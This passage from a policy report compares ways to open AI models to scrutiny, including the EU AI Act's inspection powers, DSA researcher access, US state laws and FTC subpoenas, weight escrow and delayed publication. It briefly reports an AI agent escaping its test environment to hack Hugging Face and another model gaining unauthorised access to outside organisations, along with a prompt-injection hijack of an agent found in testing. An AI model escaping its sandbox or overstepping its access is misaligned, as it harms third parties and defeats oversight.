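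Weights also contain no record of how people use the model. An auditor checking how often a chatbot had encouraged someone to stop taking medication would need the company's conversation logs, which no licence could sensibly make public. Test conversations with a downloaded copy would reveal the fault, but not how many people it had affected.

### Whether open developers disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that many developers that publish weights disclose no more about everything else than developers that don't. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the index, which scores companies on 100 questions about their data, computing, models and users. In the edition published in December 2025, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, and companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing and the effects of their models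 after release. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are among the most widely used, scored 32 or less. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, all scored above 32.

Disclosure has also declined within families of open models. *What Carries Forward*, which compares what developers disclosed about 41 models in 17 families, notes that Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave their proportions. For Llama 2, it said little more than that the data came from publicly available sources. Both releases included weights, so a rule that required only weights would have treated them alike.

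Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse surveyed more than 45 supposedly open systems in 2024, scoring each on 14 aspects of openness. They found that many were open-weight at best, and that many providers withheld information about training data to avoid scrutiny. They called this open-washing and worried that the EU's AI Act would reward it through its exemption for open-source models. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) argued that legislators had relied on a nonexistent community norm of openness about data. Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral had all been released with barely any information about their datasets.

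Documentation is now nearly universal but often lacks detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the standard description page, and about three-quarters had fields about safety. Many of these fields only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without describing how it was tested or what went wrong. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

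The cards also rarely described how other models had influenced the model in question, for example by supplying training text or grading its answers. An auditor who found strange behavior in such a model would not know whether it came from the developer's own data or from another company's model.

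## Public release compared with access for auditors and regulators

Several laws and voluntary agreements let named outsiders examine AI models or developers' records while the models stay private. These schemes apply whether or not the training data contained share-alike material, and some cover models that run only on the developer's servers. But the public gets no copy of the models or records, so the schemes' value for oversight depends heavily on who gets access and what they are free to do with it.

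### The AI Office's powers in the European Union

According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary for every general-purpose model, and providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group, called models with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one (European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*), so officials can learn of a model before its launch.

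Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Refusing an information request is punishable on its own, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

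Regulators can get more access than any share-alike proposal would give the public. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the weights, the source code, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. With access to the hosting computers, evaluators could check whether the company's service runs the model they tested, which people with published weights can only partly do. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so the developer could not learn the tests and prepare for them.

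The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. In judging their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with a developer in the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint the people with the most experience of testing leading models, who often gained it by working for the companies that made them. The experts must also keep confidential information secret, so the public may learn only what the Commission decides to publish.

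So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It calls informal "compliance dialogues" its preferred tool. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and MLex reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered safety, security, training and copyright compliance (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

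Two incidents that summer made the requests more pressing. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*. In November it asked both companies for more detail. That month an open letter urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines, and to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about themselves (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The letter suggests that the AI Office had not yet used its stronger powers.

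It may also lack the power to deal with those incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the exemption covers the incidents. A share-alike licence would not help either, since the GPL and related licences do not restrict private use.

Staffing is another limit. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers began. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

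### External evaluators and vetted researchers

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The developer picks the evaluators. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

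Evaluators often work through an interface the developer controls. *If open source is to win, it must go public* notes that developers may offer evaluators credits worth $1,000 or more, but can still monitor what they do and withdraw their access. Outsiders usually see the results as a short passage in the document the developer publishes with the model, although some evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, publish their own reports.

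The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, handles publication better than the AI Act. Under Article 40, researchers at universities and other non-profit bodies can apply to study internal data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, if the study concerns risks to society that the law covers. A national regulator, usually Ireland's because many of the companies have their European headquarters there, vets the applicants and sends the company a binding request. The company can ask for changes if the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The researchers must protect the data but also commit to publishing their results free of charge. The AI Act's rules require appointed experts to keep information secret but don't require them to commit to publishing.

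Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has been slow to produce results. Researchers could not apply for internal data until October 2025, about two years after the law began to apply to the largest platforms. Another part of the article gives researchers access to data already public on a platform. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing this access. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. An equivalent rule for AI models could use the same procedure, but it would need someone able to judge whether applicants could protect model weights from theft.

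### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to report to officials but does not give officials access to models. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which gives officials a source of information besides the developers' own reports.

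Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The first anonymised summary for the public is due from January 2027 (ZwillGen). The largest developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe any third party's involvement (Goodwin, 2025), but the law does not require them to involve a third party.

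New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act does not give outside experts the right to test a model.

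### Voluntary testing and the FTC's subpoenas

Government institutes with no legal power over developers have found flaws in AI systems. In 2025 the American institute, CAISI, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites on a user's behalf. Its testers combined two security flaws with hidden instructions to the agent and could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. A share-alike release of the weights might not have exposed these flaws, because they lay partly in the software around the model.

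Developers can decide whom to give access and when. Google told Time magazine in 2025 that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model in 2026, before the AI Office had the power to require it. A developer might offer less access in future to an institute that criticises it harshly.

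The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has legal powers but a narrower purpose. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

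The FTC can act when it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct. If a company refuses to comply with a demand, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it, and a company that defies the court risks penalties for contempt. Subpoenas can reveal who knew about a fault and what they decided, information that weights, code and data do not contain. But the FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and it has published no findings from this investigation.

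### The case against compulsory publication

The main objection to a share-alike rule is that people would misuse the models released under it, since anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals. Even a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a report in favour of shared AI, warns that requiring full openness of data and weights may bring risks of misuse. Shanklin and colleagues, who proposed the Contextual Copyleft licence, considered it viable only alongside robust regulation.

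The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts have described offenders fine-tuning freely available models on abuse material.

The public evidence is thinner for hacking. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for searching infected computers. The commands were simple, and the malware reached the model through Hugging Face, which could have blocked its access. The next month the security company ESET reported ransomware that used an open-weight OpenAI model to write its code. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

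Attackers use closed models too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The two incidents that prompted the EU's questions in 2026 also involved closed models, and neither required stolen or published weights. However, Anthropic could detect the Chinese group's activity, ban its accounts and warn the targets, which a developer cannot do when a copy of its model runs on somebody else's computer.

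In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging a release by its marginal risk, or how much it adds to what people can already do with closed models and ordinary tools. By that measure, publishing a middling language model adds little, but publishing one well ahead of every other open model could add a lot. A share-alike rule would ignore this difference, because the duty to release a model would depend on whether its training data included a Wikipedia article or a GPL library. The strongest models would be as likely to have been trained on such works as the weakest.

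Copyleft also limits what a developer can do to discourage misuse. For example, a model released under the GPL could not carry a ban on designing weapons. This may not matter much in practice. Chae and colleagues found acceptable-use policies for only 21.2% of the 500 models they examined, and they note that open-weight developers often have no practical way to monitor how people use their models.

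Filtering the training data may work better than rules about use. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons before training a model, and found that it resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material. But a user could still supply the missing facts in a prompt. Filtering is also better at removing hazardous facts than hacking ability, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

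Publication is also irreversible. In September 2026 a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer can shut down a hosted model, but not the copies of a published model that others have downloaded. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, a copy soon appeared on another page of the site. The FTC faces a similar problem. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures. That order would have achieved little if the company had already published the models.

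Training data also raises privacy problems. In 2025 Rachel Hong and colleagues examined a 0.1% sample of CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion image links and captions. They found thousands of images of identity documents and credit cards, and estimated that the whole set contained hundreds of millions of images with personal information, including faces. People had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, but nobody can enforce that right on every downloaded copy.

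Developers also object that publication would destroy their trade secrets, which lose legal protection once public. xAI made this argument against California's training-data law, which requires only a summary. Matulionyte treats trade secrets as a serious obstacle to publishing whole datasets. A licence has an advantage over a statute here because a company that accepts share-alike terms in exchange for using a work has agreed to the disclosure, whereas a company under a statutory duty could argue that the government had taken its property.

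A strict rule could discourage companies from building on shared material or contributing to it. Google, Intel and many other companies do pay programmers to improve Linux under the GPL, a share-alike licence, but Google can run Linux in its data centres without publishing its search engine. A developer that had to publish its main product in return for using Wikipedia would give up far more, and would have more reason to pay for other encyclopedias than to support Wikipedia.

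### What publication offers in return

Publication still has advantages over confidential access. Academics found CommonPool's privacy problems because they could download the data and decide for themselves what to look for. A regulator with a few dozen evaluators has to choose its questions, and will probably focus on large disasters. It is much less likely to ask why a model performs badly in Welsh, or whether it gives bad advice about a rare disease.

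People with a published model also do not have to wait for a regulator to act. The EU has tried to make outsiders less dependent on regulators through AI Office channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and through a panel of independent scientists. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*), but the Commission still decides what to do next. In the United States, an agency's priorities can change with an election.

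Public release also gives researchers access that nobody can take back. Legislators can delay or repeal inspection powers, and the EU has already postponed its rules for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027. A developer can cancel the account of a researcher who criticizes it. Researchers who have a copy of the weights can publish their findings without asking anyone, and others can repeat the work.

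The permanence of a public release helps both misusers and researchers, so whether publication is better than restricted access depends on the model. The case for publication looks stronger for most models, which are no more capable than others people can already download. For the few most capable models, which outsiders currently know least about, officials would learn more about the dangers from pre-release testing with full access, and could still act on what they found.

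### The EU's lighter duties for open-source models

The AI Act already exempts developers from some documentation requirements if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information. They do not have to prepare the documentation that other developers must provide to the AI Office on request or to companies that build on their models. Open Future lists what this documentation covers for data, including where it came from, how the developer filtered it and how it checked for bias. Developers do not have to publish any of these details to qualify for the exemption. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary.

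Share-alike licences qualify because the Act's introductory text allows a licence to require "identical or comparable terms of distribution". The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that ban commercial use or require large companies to get separate permission, which rules out Meta's licence for its Llama models.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so developers of the most powerful models face the same oversight under these rules whether or not they publish the weights. For smaller models, publication replaces part of that oversight, because the developer does not have to write the record of the data that the AI Office could otherwise request. The AI Office can still evaluate the model, but it knows less about the data than it would for a closed model of the same size.

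Small models can cause enough harm to make this exemption unreasonable. The image generators that offenders adapt are far smaller than the models in the systemic-risk group. The developer's choice of training images matters a great deal for such models, but the exemption leaves out that information. It would be better to ask open-source developers for the data documentation as well. They would lose little, since they have already released the weights, which are more valuable.

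### Mixed designs

A rule could separate what everyone receives from what only auditors receive. The developer could publish a detailed description of its data and any training code that is not sensitive, and let auditors examine the weights on its own computers. The EU already has most of what such a rule would need, including the Commission's power to demand the weights. The EU would still need to add a duty like the one in Article 40, so that auditors could publish their findings after removing dangerous details and trade secrets.

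Independent certification could protect the data in a similar way. A certifier would inspect the dataset in confidence and publish only its conclusion. Matulionyte finds that publishing datasets, publishing summaries and certification each suit some datasets but not others, and so argues for flexible rules. Creators of share-alike works could accept certification as one way to meet their terms, but they would have to trust the certifier, and someone would have to pay for it.

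Developers could also deposit their weights with a third party. Software companies have long deposited source code with escrow agents, who release it to customers if the company goes bankrupt. Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs, is a closer precedent. In 1998 its maker agreed with KDE, a free-software project that depended on Qt, that a joint foundation could publish the toolkit under a permissive licence if the company stopped releasing a free version. The agreement has survived several changes of owner. A third party holding AI weights could release them if, for example, a court found that the developer had lied to a regulator, or if the developer withdrew a model that people relied on.

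A store holding several leading developers' weights would be a prime target for spies. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping the weights and depositing only a digital fingerprint of them. If a dispute arose later, an auditor could use the fingerprint to check whether the file the developer produced was the one it had used. This would not work if the developer had deleted the file, so the rule would also have to forbid deleting it.

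Delayed publication is simpler. The Business Source License, introduced by the database company MariaDB, restricts a program's commercial use for up to four years, then becomes an open-source licence. A language model would be obsolete after four years. One year might be about right, since CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. If that gap holds, a closed model published a year after its launch would usually be weaker than models people could already download, so its release would add little risk and the developer would lose few customers. Researchers could then study a model that millions of people had used, though too late to influence its launch.

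| Scheme | Who gets access | What they get | What starts it | Penalty | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-alike licence | The public, or whoever receives the model | Weights, code or data, depending on the licence | Training on the work or sharing the model, if that needs permission | Damages or a ban on distribution | No court has ordered the release of a model |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and its experts | Documents, and access up to weights and source code | Supplying a model in the EU, then a Commission request | €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model | Requests to more than 30 companies |
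| Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer chooses | Usually access through an interface | A new model with systemic risk | Fines under the AI Act, if the developer breaches the Act | Mostly short published summaries |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Platform data | An approved application | 6% of turnover | X fined €120 million |
| SB 53 | California officials | Incident reports and risk summaries | An incident, or a regular deadline | $1 million per violation | First public summary due from 2027 |
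| RAISE Act | New York officials | Incident reports and safety plans | An incident, or a new model | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| Voluntary testing | Government institutes | Models, sometimes before release | The developer's consent | None | Security flaws found and fixed |
| FTC subpoenas | The FTC | Documents and testimony | Suspected harm to consumers | Court enforcement | Investigation under way |
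| Public data description, weights for auditors | The public and auditors respectively | The description; the weights | A statute or licence | Whatever the statute sets | Untried as a package |
| Deposit | A third party, then perhaps the public | Weights or their fingerprint | The end of training; release after a set event | Whatever the statute or contract sets | The Qt agreement, for software |
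| Delayed publication | The public | Weights, and perhaps code | A fixed date | Whatever the statute or licence sets | In use for software |

A statute could require developers to deposit a model's fingerprint once training ends, whether or not they ever offer the model to customers. That would give regulators a list of the models that companies use only in-house, which share-alike licences do not affect. The deposit would cost the developer almost nothing and reveal nothing about the model itself, so the usual objections about misuse and trade secrets would hardly apply.
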